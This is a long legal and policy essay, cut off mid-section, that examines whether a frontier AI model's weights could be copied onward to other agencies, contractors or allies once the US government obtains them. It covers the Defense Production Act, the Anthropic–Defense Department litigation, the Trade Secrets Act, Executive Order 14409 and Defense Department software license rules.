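# Who Could Receive AI Model Weights Once the US Government Holds Them

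## How the government could come to hold a model's weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. Developers store them as files, and anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model. The leading American companies mostly keep the files of their strongest models to themselves and sell access instead. The US government buys a good deal of that access, some of it for military and intelligence work. In February 2026 it threatened to use a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry against one company.

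If the government came to hold a model's weights, whether under such an order or by agreement, other agencies, contractors, national laboratories and allied governments might ask for copies. Whether they could get them depends mostly on law, but some facts about computers need explaining first, because they make weights unlike most things that governments requisition.

### Custody and access

A model's weights are numbers in a file, so a copy has the same abilities as the original, and so does a copy of that copy. When someone copies the weights, the company that trained the model keeps its own files and can go on serving customers from them. But it loses exclusivity, and with that any practical say over who runs the model and for what purpose.

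Custody means holding a copy of the weights on systems one controls, whereas access means using the model through an interface while someone else keeps the weights. A company that gives only access can refuse a request, watch for misuse or cut a customer off, but it can't do any of this when the customer runs its own copy.

The best public evidence on this point comes from the lawsuits between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Department of Defense (called the Department of War in official documents of 2026). According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's part in a deployment ends once it has provided the model to the Department or to a prime contractor. After that, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type. Anthropic cannot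 update the model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. The company's usage policy binds the Department only by contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

So someone other than the developer already had working copies of Claude before anyone spoke of compulsion. But Department officials could not necessarily copy the files out. If a contractor or cloud provider runs the machines and keeps the credentials, the Department has something closer to access than to possession.

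### Contracts, testing agreements and orders

The government would ordinarily get a model's weights through a contract. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* reported in February 2026 that Claude was the only model in the military's classified systems, and that it was used in the Venezuela operation through Anthropic's partnership with the software company Palantir. Contracts can also put a commercial model inside a government laboratory, as at Los Alamos. In each case the company can bargain over terms before it delivers anything.

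Testing agreements are also voluntary, and usually narrower. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their new models, according to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI model access*. The companies would reportedly supply models with safeguards reduced or disabled so that the center could test for capabilities relevant to national security. An evaluator can do much of this testing through an interface, without holding the weights. If a company did hand over the weights for testing, though, the government would hold a version with fewer built-in refusals than the one sold to the public.

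The remaining route is a compelled transfer, in which the government obtains weights through a legal order rather than by free agreement. The obvious statute for this is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. Whichever route the weights take, onward sharing is any later transfer from the body that first received them to another agency, contractor, laboratory or government.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

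In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) describes the two parts of the DPA that are relevant to AI and considers what the government could lawfully have demanded in February.

Title I lets the president compel companies to act, first by requiring them to perform government orders ahead of all others. For an AI company, that would mean giving the government priority access to the product everyone else buys. Defense procurement relies on this power routinely, and nobody in the Anthropic dispute questioned it. Title I also lets the president make a capable company accept and perform a contract. Finally, it lets him decide who gets goods, services and the use of facilities, in what amounts and on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War.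 The allocation power has seen little use since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces on whose work Rozenshtein draws, although both the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies during the pandemic.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government gather information. President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, to make AI companies report on their training runs, their weights and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Whether the government could also use Title VII to demand the weights themselves, which are a form of information, is an open question. Title VII also has a confidentiality clause, which matters once the government holds confidential information.

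Rozenshtein's test for two other government demands also applies to whether Title I of the DPA could compel a company to deliver weights. The test is whether the government wants an existing product, perhaps on new terms, or a new one. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, read the DPA broadly as letting the government force a company to make things it does not ordinarily make. Baker replies that Congress should have said so clearly if it had meant this. The major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear words from Congress before they accept a claim of vast executive power, also supports the company's position. In addition, a Commerce Department regulation lets a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply.

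A company that has only ever sold access could plausibly say that its weights are an item it does not supply. Anthropic would have a harder time, since it already provides models for installation on the Department's systems. The government could say that it wants the same file on different terms, and Anthropic would then have to rely on the regulation's other relevant ground for refusal, that the buyer will not meet the seller's regular terms. Neither ground is secure, because the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably tilts a dispute over terms toward the government. I would read it the same way for weights that a company already ships, but I am much less confident about weights that have never left the company.

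Few companies would test an order's legality by refusing to comply, because noncompliance carries criminal penalties. Rozenshtein, citing the lawyer Charlie Bullock, reports that a company would more likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days.

Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. When Rozenshtein wrote, they ran through September 2026. A stopgap spending law that President Trump signed in early September extended a batch of expiring authorities, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among them. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) gives December 11, 2026 as the last possible date for authority granted under that law. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), published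 in late October, counted a further stopgap among the likely outcomes. A lapse would stop new orders under Title I but would not erase a copy that a company had already delivered.

The administration uses the Defense Production Act. In June, CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported a memo that relied on it for voluntary agreements with munitions makers. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes a determination that authorizes purchases and financial support for petroleum projects. Neither action forces an unwilling company to hand anything over.

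### The threat to Anthropic

The dispute began over terms of use in fall 2025, when the Department and Anthropic were discussing a new deployment of Claude. The Department insisted that Anthropic drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses", which would also have covered the Department's contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar language into every AI contract the Department signs.

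On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, the Department would designate it a "supply chain risk", which shuts a company out of defense procurement. Hegseth warned that the Department might instead invoke the DPA to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

Accounts differ on how far such an order would have gone. The court's findings describe an order about terms only. Axios, citing a senior defense official, described a plan to make Anthropic adapt the model itself to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. Rozenshtein thought a demand about terms was more likely, and that forced retraining would be much harder to defend because a retrained model looks like a new product. In none of these accounts does the Department demand the weights themselves. It had little reason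 to, because Claude was already running on systems that Anthropic could not reach.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Hegseth formalized it on March 3 under two statutes. No DPA order appears in the court's account. The court remarked that the two threats conflicted, since a DPA order would have treated the company as essential to national security.

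Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, with conflicting results. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, finding that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. In Washington, Anthropic challenged the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The federal appeals court there refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it on September 25, according to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes the difference to the statutes, because the appeals court read FASCSA as not requiring a bad motive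 by the company. One of the three judges dissented on that point.

The appeals court also had to decide how much control a developer keeps over a model it has delivered. By then, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court found it enough for the designation that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. Both rulings are therefore consistent with the fact that matters most for copying, which is that the developer has no remote control over the copy already in place.

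On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials backed the request (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*), and the government opposed it on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the request.

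As of late November 2026, no compelled transfer of a frontier model's weights is on the public record, though a secret order would not appear there. The courts have not ruled out such a transfer. The March injunction expressly left the government free to take any lawful action that had been open to it on February 27, which would include a DPA order, if lawful.

### Model M and the argument to be tested

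No such transfer is on record, so this section uses a hypothetical one. Model M is a frontier model with one trillion parameters (learned numbers). Its developer delivers the weights to an office in the Department of Defense under a Defense Production Act (DPA) order.

At one byte per parameter, Model M takes up 10¹² bytes, or about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a network link of ten gigabits per second takes 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Running the model takes more hardware, because the AI chips must hold roughly a terabyte in their fast memory. That requires one or two data-center servers, which an agency or a large contractor can afford.

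One order under Title I for Model M is enough to supply every later holder, because the weights can be copied. When the government allocated a ton of aluminum to one factory, no other factory could use it, and each new claimant needed a new decision and more metal. Since each copy of the weights takes thirteen minutes, even a restraining order issued within days could come after a great many copies had been made.

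It is tempting to conclude that, after a compelled transfer, the only thing between Model M and the next recipient is the executive branch's own restraint. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. No secrecy law bars sharing inside the government.
2. The government can treat contractors as part of itself.
3. The executive can approve release to allies.
4. A company can win only money, and only afterwards.
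5. Technical locks fail when the holder controls the machines or can compel the keys.

Therefore nothing outside the executive limits copying.

Each of the first three premises allows transfer to a different class of recipient, so if one failed, the others would still hold. For instance, if contractors needed the company's consent, the Department could still send Model M to an intelligence agency. Premises 4 and 5 affect every recipient, because a court that could stop a transfer in advance, or a lock that the government could not get past, would limit copying to all of them.

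The conclusion is also compatible with the executive having strict rules of its own about who may see what, as long as nobody outside the executive can enforce them. The five premises are not enough to establish the conclusion, because they leave out Congress, which could write a limit on copying into the next renewal of the DPA.

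## The legal duty to keep a company's secrets

Taken literally, the argument's first premise is false. The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information unless the law authorizes it, and it has no general exception for sharing that information with employees of other departments. It is less clear how much the Act would restrict the Defense Department office that has Model M, because Congress did not define "disclose" and other laws can authorize disclosure.

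### Who and what the Trade Secrets Act covers

Congress created the Act in 1948 by merging three older statutes. The oldest, from 1864, barred tax officers from revealing what they learned about the businesses they inspected.

The Act covers officers and employees of the United States and its agencies, and Congress has added a few other specific groups. An older version of the Act, in NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information*, lists people acting for a federal housing regulator, certain Justice Department antitrust agents, and private employees assigned to an agency under chapter 37 of title 5, a staff exchange program. People who work for a company on an ordinary government contract are not on the list. Because Congress named one group of private employees, a court would probably not extend the Act to others, especially since it is a criminal statute. The Justice Department's *Protection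 Of Government Property*, an archived page for prosecutors, lists federal employment as the first thing they must prove.

An official who sent Model M to a contractor without legal authority could therefore be guilty of a crime. A contractor's engineer who then copied it to another company would not be guilty, at least under this Act, though he might be breaking a nondisclosure agreement. In commercial space law, Congress has closed this gap for certain contractors of the Secretary of Transportation. *Disclosing information* (51 U.S.C. 50916) puts them under the same restriction as federal employees.

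The Act protects any information that "concerns or relates to" a company's trade secrets, processes or operations, among other things. It does not matter how the government came by the information, as long as it reached the employee "in the course of his employment or official duties". Weights delivered under a Title I order qualify as easily as weights delivered under a contract. The government might reply that it received a product, as if it had bought a truck, and not information about the company. But the weights are both. Much of their commercial value depends on competitors not having the file, which is what makes something a trade secret. (A developer that has published its weights can't make this claim.)

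The Act restricts access much less. On most readings, the Department could let the whole government use Model M through an interface without disclosing the secret.

The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the offender must also lose his job, according to PolicyRisk, a website that reproduces and summarizes federal statutes. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page of federal enforcement data, showed two for fiscal year 2026 as of August. The Justice Department decides whom to prosecute, so the current administration is unlikely to charge an official who shares Model M because the president wants it shared. A later administration could bring charges, normally within five years, unless the president had pardoned the official.

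### Whether another agency counts as an outsider

An employee must not publish, divulge, disclose or make known protected information "in any manner or to any extent" without authority. Congress did not specify who the recipient must be. In ordinary English, an official who sends Model M's weights to the National Security Agency has disclosed them, because the agency did not have them before.

Elsewhere in federal law, "disclosing" information can also mean sharing it within the government. A health regulation in eCFR's *Confidentiality of information* bars officials from disclosing anything that falls under the Trade Secrets Act, but makes an exception for other agencies that help carry out the same program. That exception would be unnecessary if sharing information with another agency never counted as disclosure. One of the statutes that Congress merged into the Act was stricter. It covered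 confidential statistics that companies gave to a bureau of the Commerce Department, and it allowed the bureau's director to show the individual reports only to the bureau's own sworn employees.

There are some arguments against applying the duty to exchanges between agencies. When Congress merged the three statutes, it dropped the rule about sworn employees and kept the looser wording of the other two. In the nineteenth century, Congress had mostly worried about careless or corrupt tax agents. Agencies also routinely exchange business information, and it would be strange if each exchange were a potential crime.

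That oddity mostly disappears because the Act forbids only unauthorized disclosure. The better reading is that passing Model M to another agency is disclosure, so the Department needs legal authority to do it.

### What authorizes a disclosure

In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court explained what "authorized by law" means. As a government contractor, Chrysler had to send the Defense Logistics Agency, part of the Defense Department, reports on its workforce and affirmative action programs. In May 1975 the agency told Chrysler that outsiders had requested documents about its Newark, Delaware, plant under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to see government records. The agency rejected Chrysler's objections and set a release date. Chrysler sued on that date, and a federal court temporarily barred the release.

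FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In Chrysler Corp. v. Brown, the Supreme Court held that the exemption allows an agency to withhold such material but does not require it to. A rival company or a journalist therefore could not use FOIA to force the Department to hand over Model M's weights. The exemption does not determine whether the Department may give them to another agency.

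The government argued that Congress meant the Trade Secrets Act to cover leakers and not the official decisions of agency heads. If the Court had accepted this, the Secretary of Defense could make any transfer of Model M lawful under the Act by approving it. The Court rejected the argument, partly because two of the three statutes that Congress merged into the Act had expressly applied to senior officials.

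The government also relied on a Labor Department regulation that allowed disclosure. The Court agreed that a regulation can count as law, but only if it affects people's rights and obligations, rests on power that Congress granted, and was issued through the procedures Congress requires. The Labor Department's regulation did not qualify. It rested on an executive order against job discrimination, and the Court found that Congress was not thinking about the release of trade secrets when it passed any of the statutes that might have supported the order. The department had also skipped the usual public notice and comment. The government could not rely on 5 U.S.C. 301 either, because it is a "housekeeping" statute that lets department heads make rules about the custody and use of their own records.

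A memo from the Secretary of Defense permitting copies of Model M would therefore not be enough, nor would a departmental rule on record-keeping or an executive order not based on a statute. Justice Marshall noted in a concurrence that agencies could otherwise write their own exceptions to a law that Congress passed to control them. The lack of notice and comment would be less of a problem for the Defense Department than it was for the Labor Department, because Congress exempted rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function from that procedure, but the Defense Department would still need a grant of power from Congress.

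The most obvious place for the government to look for authority to share the weights is the DPA. It could argue that a Title I order allocating Model M to three agencies and a laboratory authorizes delivery to all four. The company would reply that in *Chrysler* the Court refused to treat a power to collect information as a power to release it, and that an order to deliver weights to one office likewise does not license that office to distribute them.

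Both arguments seem right within their limits. The Court asked whether a judge could reasonably conclude that Congress's grant of power "contemplates" the rule allowing disclosure. The allocation power fits delivery to recipients named in the order much better than it fits a later decision by the receiving office to make more copies. A lot would therefore depend on how officials drafted the order. If they named a single recipient, the Department would need other authority to share the weights, and it might well find some in the statutes on cooperation between agencies.

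### How a company could enforce the Act

The Court held that Chrysler could not sue under the Trade Secrets Act, because it found no sign that Congress had wanted to let companies do so. But it held that a company can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on court review of agency decisions. Under that statute, courts set aside agency action that is "not in accordance with law", which includes a disclosure that violates the Trade Secrets Act. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the Trade Secrets Act covered Chrysler's documents.

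Chrysler won a temporary order before the agency released the documents, and the Supreme Court confirmed that a court can review a planned disclosure. This is already a problem for the fourth premise, that a company can win only money, and only after the disclosure.

But Chrysler knew about the planned release because the agency had told it. The restraining order also required the agency to give five days' notice before releasing any similar documents, which is how Chrysler learned in July 1975 of a request about its plant in Hamtramck, Michigan. The Trade Secrets Act itself requires no notice. If one classified system sends Model M to another in thirteen minutes, the developer will probably never learn of a transfer it could have challenged. A developer that sued as soon as it received the DPA order could ask the court for a notice condition like Chrysler's, which may be the most useful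 request it could make. A judge would be more hesitant to impose that condition on a classified military program than on personnel reports.

### The Defense Production Act's own secrecy clause

The confidentiality clause in Title VII of the DPA, section 705(d) (50 U.S.C. 4555(d)), protects "Information obtained under this section" if the president considers it confidential or the company that supplies it requests confidentiality. Nobody may then publish or disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". A willful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

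The clause covers more people than the Trade Secrets Act. It applies to "any person", so a contractor's engineer could be guilty of violating it. But the president can lift it by determining that national defense requires doing so. The clause sets no procedure for that determination and doesn't require him to notify the company, and courts rarely second-guess a president on such a judgment.

Whether the clause covers weights delivered under a Title I order depends on the words "under this section". Section 705 also gives the president power to gather information by demanding reports, subpoenaing documents, inspecting premises and taking sworn testimony.

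On the narrow reading, the clause protects only information the government gathers with its section 705 power. The Defense Department received Model M under Title I, so the clause would not apply. The wording supports this reading. Section 705 elsewhere uses "this chapter" for the whole DPA, so "this section" presumably means something smaller. In October 1992, Congress also put a nearly identical clause into defense procurement law. That clause, in *Data collection authority of President* (10 U.S.C. 4818), protects information "obtained under subsection (a)", the subsection on demanding reports and testimony.

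On the broad reading, the clause covers Model M because weights are information, and section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he needs it to administer the DPA. An order to deliver a file is arguably one way of obtaining information, even if the order cites only Title I. The company could add that Congress can hardly have wanted to protect a company's answers to a questionnaire but not its most valuable asset.

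The narrow reading is more natural. In 1950, Congress had in mind deliveries of goods like steel and aluminum, which contain no secrets, so the drafters had little reason to think about a delivery that is also a disclosure. A court that found the result unfair could still point to the Trade Secrets Act as filling the gap. But the company could claim the clause's protection if the government demanded weights under section 705 itself, or cited that section as a fallback in case Title I failed. It could also claim that protection for test results or technical documents it sent in response to a section 705 demand.

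Even where the clause applies, it may not restrain sharing between agencies. From 1953 to 1992, section 705 had an extra paragraph about information collected by the Office of Price Stabilization, which ran price controls during the Korean War. It barred disclosing that information "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Government lawyers would infer that the general clause, which lacks those words, leaves agencies free to share. They could also cite the requirement that the government make sure no other agency already has adequate data before demanding data from a company, which makes most sense if agencies can get data from one another. The case for treating another agency as an outsider is therefore weaker under section 705(d) than under the Trade Secrets Act.

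Section 705 would lapse along with most of the DPA. A neighboring provision preserves lawsuits and prosecutions over rights and offenses that arose before the expiry date, but it does not clearly allow prosecution for a later disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act has no expiry date, so after a lapse it would be the company's main statutory protection.

### What Congress has written for other secrets

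Congress has been far more specific about who may receive other kinds of business secrets. Two of the clearest examples are in the same chapter of the U.S. Code as the DPA. One covers what companies file with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies, chaired by the Treasury Secretary, that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses (50 U.S.C. 4565(c)). The other, in PolicyRisk's *Exemption From Disclosure* (50 U.S.C. 4588), covers filings about American investment abroad in sensitive technologies. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* (22 U.S.C. 6744) also sets detailed rules for information the government acquires under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and ProPublica's *21 USC 331(j)* does so for the trade secrets of drug and food makers.

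| Law | Who may receive the information | Who decides | Notice to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) | Anyone, if another law authorizes it | Congress, or an agency using power from Congress | None required |
| DPA section 705(d) (50 U.S.C. 4555(d)) | No list | The president | None required |
| Foreign-investment review (50 U.S.C. 4565(c)) | US government bodies; governments of allies and partners; Congress; participants in legal proceedings; anyone the parties agree to | The Treasury Secretary, for US bodies and allies | None required |
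| Outbound investment (50 U.S.C. 4588) | The same, plus others where disclosure is in the national security interest | The Treasury Secretary, for US bodies and allies | None required |
| Chemical weapons (22 U.S.C. 6744) | The treaty's Technical Secretariat and member countries; Congress; agencies enforcing the law; others in the national interest | The treaty's terms, for its members; the agency concerned, for the national interest | 30 days before a national-interest disclosure, with an exception for national security or law enforcement needs |
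| Drug law (21 U.S.C. 331(j)) | The health department; courts in cases under the drug law | Congress, through a fixed list | None required |

The foreign-investment rule allows the Treasury Secretary to send a filing to another American agency or to an allied government, but only as far as national security requires and subject to confidentiality and classification rules. Sharing is under the Secretary's "exclusive direction and authorization", so an agency that receives a filing has no power under the clause to pass it on. Congress also encouraged the Secretary to set up a formal process for exchanging information with allies. The outbound-investment rule repeats most of these terms but adds a broad exception for any disclosure that officials find to be in the national security interest.

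If the Defense Department wanted to send Model M to the United Kingdom, the developer could cite these clauses to argue that Congress knew how to authorize sharing secrets with allies, did so expressly for investment filings, and included no equivalent in Title I. The government would answer that Congress needed to mention allies in the investment laws only because it had first imposed a special secrecy rule there, and that it attached no such rule to deliveries under Title I. That answer works for the DPA, but the Department would still need legal authority from some source to satisfy the Trade Secrets Act.

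Under the chemical weapons law, the government must share confidential business information with the treaty's Technical Secretariat and with other member countries as the treaty provides. The members include Russia and China, so this duty is not limited to friendly countries. But if an agency wants to release information because it thinks the national interest requires it, the company normally gets 30 days' notice and may object, and the U.S. Code sets out how objections are handled. A Model M developer with the same right would learn of a planned release in time to go to court, as Chrysler did.

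The drug law is the strictest of the six. Its trade secrets clause lets officials reveal certain trade secrets to the health department's own staff and to courts in cases under the drug law, and gives the health secretary no power to add recipients. Health officials once asked the Justice Department whether they could hand over secret documents from vaccine manufacturers in a lawsuit, even though the manufacturers had conditionally consented. Congress wrote a separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Confidential information* (21 U.S.C. 379), to let the secretary give confidential business information to contractors who need it for their work. Congress would have had little reason to write it if contractors automatically counted as part of the department, so the provision weakens the argument's second premise.

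Congress has also allowed officials to share trade secrets. The egg inspection law, as printed in the 2000 U.S. Code, lets officials reveal them to authorized representatives of the federal government and of "any State or other government". A similar clause for AI weights would let the government share them with other agencies, and perhaps with allies.

Congress can write a list of permitted recipients, name a single official who must approve each one, or require advance notice. But most of these laws leave the decision to someone in the executive branch. If Congress copied the foreign-investment rule for weights, one identifiable official would have to approve each new recipient of Model M, but that official would answer to the president. To give anyone outside the executive branch a real say, Congress would need something closer to the drug law's fixed list, combined with the chemical weapons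 law's 30 days' notice. It would also have to narrow the national security exception, since the government would invoke it for almost any transfer of a military model.

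## Conditions attached when the weights are handed over

The Trade Secrets Act applies whatever the company and the government have agreed. A company can also attach its own terms when it hands over the weights. If it is worried about copying, it most needs a use limit, which sets out what the recipient may do with the weights and who it may pass them to.

A duty of secrecy restricts a recipient less than a use limit does, because the recipient can keep the weights secret and still copy them. If the Defense Department office received Model M with only a promise of confidentiality, it could copy the weights to fifty of its own classified servers without disclosing them. If the promise allowed sharing with people who sign the same promise, the office could also give the weights to a contractor. A use limit could prevent both, for instance by allowing one named office to keep one copy on listed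 machines until a fixed date. An office can also break a use limit without disclosing anything, by running the model for a forbidden purpose.

The five-premise argument omits conditions attached to the handover. If those conditions bind the government and still apply after a compelled transfer, something outside the executive branch does limit copying.

### Executive Order 14409

The administration's main public document on the terms for giving the government early access to a frontier model is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Section 3 directed several departments and agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security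 Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A developer that joins would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

Section 3(b)(ii) makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access will steal or leak the model), intellectual property, use, and nondisclosure. Because the section lists use separately from nondisclosure, the framework could include limits on use, such as a ban on further copies.

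The order has no rules on sharing a model after it is handed over. The recipient is "the Federal Government" rather than a particular agency, so a government lawyer could argue that a model passing from the NSA to the Energy Department never leaves the recipient. The order also does not require anyone to delete anything when the 30 days end, or specify who judges which requirements are appropriate.

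The order calls only for access, and these gaps pose much less risk to a developer that keeps the weights. If a developer hands the weights over, it has to fill the gaps itself in a written agreement.

Other parts of the administration's policy favor wider distribution. Section 2 of the same order directed the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Three days later, Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, directing officials to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials could meet both goals by providing access to the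 models without sharing the weights, but an agency that already had the weights could easily meet them by copying the weights.

A developer could not enforce the order's conditions in court, because under section 5(c) the order creates no rights against the government. At most, it could sue for breach of an agreement it had signed under the framework. Section 5(a) also preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so a developer that declined to join could still face a DPA order.

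### The unpublished framework

The agencies reportedly finished the framework around August 1. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the three companies jointly submitted edits. The companies may therefore know whether the framework limits copying, but the public doesn't. As of October 13, it was also unclear whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

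The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the text on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30, the government responded by withholding all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page framework dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

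The government withheld letters and emails naming trusted partners partly under FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, because it had drawn the names from customer lists that companies supplied in confidence. That would help a developer, because it would make it hard for the government to deny that weights are confidential too. For the framework itself, the government relied on other exemptions, including the one for national security. If the text is classified, a developer might have to argue about its own terms partly in closed proceedings.

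The framework does not appear to have been published since. On December 3, the White House announced deadlines under a separate voluntary accord with AI companies. As described in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), these deadlines concern the companies' own boards, auditors and internal controls, not the government's handling of models.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner doubts that the framework is voluntary in practice. He points out that on June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. Conner is a critic of the administration writing for an advocacy group, but these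 events suggest that a developer has less room to insist on a use limit than "voluntary" implies.

The Mondaq analysis advises developers to consider what materials they will share, who will receive them, and how the recipients will protect the weights. The list of recipients could grow, because the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the government's evaluation standards. A use limit that named only the NSA would keep the weights from those centers unless the developer agreed.

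### The main kinds of software license

When the Defense Department buys software, its rights depend mainly on whether the product is commercial and, if not, on who paid to develop it. The rules are in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Department's addition to the general procurement rules. The table applies them to Model M, assuming its weights count as software.

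| License | When it normally applies | Other federal agencies | Contractors | Allied governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial terms | Software sold to the public | Only if the license allows it | Only if the license allows it | Only if the license allows it |
| Restricted rights | Noncommercial software developed with private money | Yes, if the sender destroys its own copies and notifies the company | Only for certain support and repair work | No, without the company's permission |
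| Government-purpose rights | Noncommercial software developed with mixed funding | Yes | Yes, for government purposes and under a duty of nondisclosure | Yes, for government purposes |
| Unlimited rights | Software developed entirely with government money | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under commercial terms, the Department gets only the rights in the license and must negotiate for more. Almost every commercial software license forbids redistribution, so a developer would normally be well protected. However, the Department is meant to use the license that a company customarily gives the public, and a developer that sells only access to its models has no such license for its weights. The parties would have to write one.

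Restricted rights are the closest existing thing to a limit on copying. The Defense Department could move Model M to another agency without the developer's permission, but it would have to tell the developer and could not keep a copy. The standard clause also allows the program to run on only one computer at a time unless the contract permits more. That rule was written for an older kind of software and would hamper a model spread across two servers.

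Government-purpose rights are much broader. The DFARS definition of a government purpose includes transfers by the United States to foreign governments, so the Department could send Model M to the United Kingdom without the developer's consent. These rights normally last five years and then become unlimited rights.

This category could apply even to a developer that paid for all of its own training. If the Department helps pay to adapt the model for military use, the adapted version may be noncommercial software with mixed funding. The rules are meant to limit this by tracing funding to the smallest separable part of a program, such as a subroutine. But further training can change numbers throughout the weights, leaving no separate part that the government paid for. A careful developer would settle the rights in the adapted version before accepting the money.

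It is also uncertain whether weights are software. The DFARS definition of a computer program centers on instructions that make a computer do something, while weights are numbers that another program reads. If weights count as technical data instead, the equivalent category for privately funded work is limited rights, which lets the government copy the data anywhere within the government. Disclosure outside the government remains mostly forbidden, with a narrow exception for foreign governments that need the data for evaluation or information. The developer would lose the rule that requires the sender to destroy its copies. The contract could avoid this dispute by stating that the weights are software or by setting the limit directly.

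Many military AI deals don't use these categories. The Department often buys prototypes through "other transactions", agreements that fall outside most procurement rules, and the parties then negotiate the rights from scratch.

The administration has been rewriting the federal procurement rules since 2025, and the Defense Department has been revising its supplement as part of that effort. The revisions appear to have kept the main license categories. The clause printed in a contract normally governs it, so a later revision would not by itself expand the government's rights in a model already delivered. In future contracts, the Department has more freedom to change the rules for software than for technical data, because the statute on rights in technical data excludes software.

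### Whether the terms survive compulsion

A use limit in a freely negotiated contract binds the government because the government agreed to it. Under a DPA order, the government might refuse to accept any limit, and whether it can depends partly on which Title I power it uses.

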